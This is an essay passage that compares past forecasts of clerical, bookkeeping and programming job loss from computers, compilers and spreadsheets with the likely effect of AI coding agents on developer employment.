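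Hunt and Hunt gave several reasons for their forecast. The fears of the 1960s, during the first wave of office computers, had not come true. Clerks worked in every industry, especially growing ones. The evidence for large productivity gains came mostly from undocumented articles in trade journals. They also criticised two gloomier forecasts, one by Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin and one by David Roessner, for assuming that office work would be revolutionised but demand would stay the same. If office work became much cheaper, they argued, prices would fall and people would buy more of the services that depend on it. The same criticism applies to any forecast of programmers' jobs that treats demand for software as fixed.

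The Hunts were right that clerical employment would not collapse. Clerical jobs grew from 16.4 million in 1983 to 18.7 million in 2000, but that was a 14% increase while total employment grew by 34%. They had misjudged the pace, and the critics they dismissed were right about the direction of the trend. Clerical job growth almost stopped in the 1990s, and the clerical share of employment kept falling for two decades afterward. The Hunts had good data on the previous thirty years, but the trend reversed just as they published. They had warned that long-range forecasts were of limited value.

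Frey and Osborne overestimated how quickly computers would replace bookkeepers. The 2013 version of their study gave bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. The number of full-time bookkeepers fell by 18% over the next six years, but by 2025 it was 11% higher than in 2013, at least on FRED's series. BLS projects that bookkeeping employment will fall by about 6% over ten years.

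Their figure was the probability that machines could do the job, not a forecast of how many clerks would lose theirs, so employment figures alone can't disprove it. Accounting software had arguably been able to do most of the listed tasks for years. Similar ratings are still common. Germany's Institute for Employment Research rates the tasks of tax clerks as 100% automatable. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) explains that this rating, too, measures only technical feasibility, while adoption depends on regulation, how companies are organised, and demand.

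Frey and Osborne also gave accountants a 0.94 probability of automation, yet there are still about as many accountants as in 2000. They gave computer programmers 0.48 and application developers 0.04. Employment has since fallen for programmers and grown for developers, consistent with those scores, but Frey and Osborne scored developers low because they wrongly assumed that machines couldn't do creative work.

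Evans thinks all exposure scores are close to useless. He points out that any analysis of exposure to computers in the 1970s would have put accountants near the top, yet their numbers kept rising. He adds that scores miss changes in the business around a job, as when the internet took away the classified advertising that paid journalists' salaries. The second point is strong, but the first holds only if bookkeepers are left out. Bookkeepers and accountants together made up 3.0% of American workers in 1983 and about 1.8% in the mid-2020s. An analyst in 1979 who rated accounting work as highly exposed and concluded that its share of the workforce would shrink would have been right. She could not have learned from the score that one of the two occupations would bear nearly all of the loss, or that it would take forty years.

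### Compilers and the end of programming

People have predicted since the 1950s that programmers would no longer be needed. The first programmers planned a calculation, and then they or lower-paid coders translated the plan by hand into numeric instructions for a particular machine. A *compiler* is a program that does this translation automatically from something closer to ordinary algebra or English. People at the time called it "automatic programming". In 1954, IBM's researchers expected FORTRAN, one of the first widely used languages of this kind, to virtually eliminate coding and debugging. In 1982 the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, about tools that would let office staff build their own systems.

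In 1954, "coding" meant writing numeric machine instructions. Compilers eliminated nearly all of that work, and the separate job of coder vanished. The word then came to mean writing in FORTRAN and its successors, but employment grew. Between 1983 and 2000, the number of computer programmers in the United States rose from 443,000 to 699,000, and the number of systems analysts and computer scientists rose from 276,000 to 1.8 million.

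As employment grew, the jobs moved towards design, much as they had in accounting. In the census's consistent categories, the number of programmers fell by 6% in the 1990s while the number of software engineers almost tripled. The number of full-time programming jobs has since fallen by about half, and the decline in the earlier employment figures continues that shift.

The history of compilers is the most encouraging precedent for software engineers, because it concerns the same occupation and the same kind of tool. But the price of computing also fell by many orders of magnitude over the same decades, which made new kinds of software worthwhile, from payroll systems to web shops. Programming tools may have had a modest effect on demand compared with cheap hardware. Language models make software cheaper to write, but the price of the computers that run it is not falling comparably.

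### How far the comparison holds for language models

VisiCalc automated only recalculation. A coding agent can write code, run tests, trace faults and draft documentation. In one survey, the first three tasks took up about half of developers' week. A tool that broad should be compared with the whole computerisation of accounting, including accounting packages, company-wide databases and online banking, rather than with the spreadsheet alone. That longer process removed about 40% of bookkeeping jobs while the workforce grew by more than half.

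The decline in bookkeeping jobs also took four decades, averaging about 1.3% a year. If people work for around forty years, about 2.5% of an occupation retires each year, so employers could have shrunk bookkeeping at that speed without dismissing anyone, by replacing only half of those who left. Chen and Stratton's most extreme scenario, with 76% fewer engineers by 2031, would need a fall of about 25% a year, which retirements could not absorb. Recalculation was also much the same task in 1999 as in 1979, whereas language models went from completing lines of code to finishing a week's work in about four years.

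A personal computer with a spreadsheet cost about as much in 1984 as a year of AI coding tools can cost now. The computer was about $3,000 and VisiCalc less than $200, which together is roughly $10,000 at today's prices. By April 2026, the company that ordered its engineers to double their output was spending $856 per developer on Claude Code each month, or about $10,300 a year. The 1984 buyer paid once, but the AI bill comes every year and has been rising. Employers therefore have a stronger reason to check whether the extra output is worth having, and companies with less money to spend could adopt the tools more slowly.

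People who took up spreadsheets were often doing work that specialists had previously done for them. Frankston recalls in AB magazine's *Fintech's footprint* that finance people wanted VisiCalc while programmers were unimpressed. At an insurance company in Hartford, the chief financial officer couldn't get the figures he wanted from his experts, so he took an Apple computer home for a weekend and produced them himself. The following week his staff came to learn the program. Levy saw this as a threat to the data-processing departments that had controlled company computers. Employment in data-processing occupations nevertheless kept growing for years, perhaps because managers who had built one model wanted bigger ones connected to the company's own data.

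Coding agents have spread in the opposite order, starting with programmers. If people in other jobs also start building their own tools, some will no longer need a developer, and others will bring developers half-working programs to repair and maintain. The spreadsheet precedent suggests that the second group could be large, as long as the repairs still need a person.

Accountants could move to what-if analysis because computers in 1984 could calculate any scenario but couldn't suggest one, judge whether it was realistic or explain the result to a client. Language models can already do some of each, so the comparison with spreadsheets is weakest here. Even in the earlier period, computers automated some of the new work they had created. By Hunt and Hunt's count, the United States had 868 computer operators in 1950 and more than 400,000 in 1980, the fastest growth of any clerical occupation.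 They loaded tapes, started programs and watched the machines. During the 1990s their number in the labour force fell by 60%, as computers needed less manual operation.

Technology created the operators' jobs and then removed most of them over about fifty years. For developers, the equivalent new work is instructing agents and reviewing what they produce. At the company with the order to double output, automated reviewers already cover most changes.
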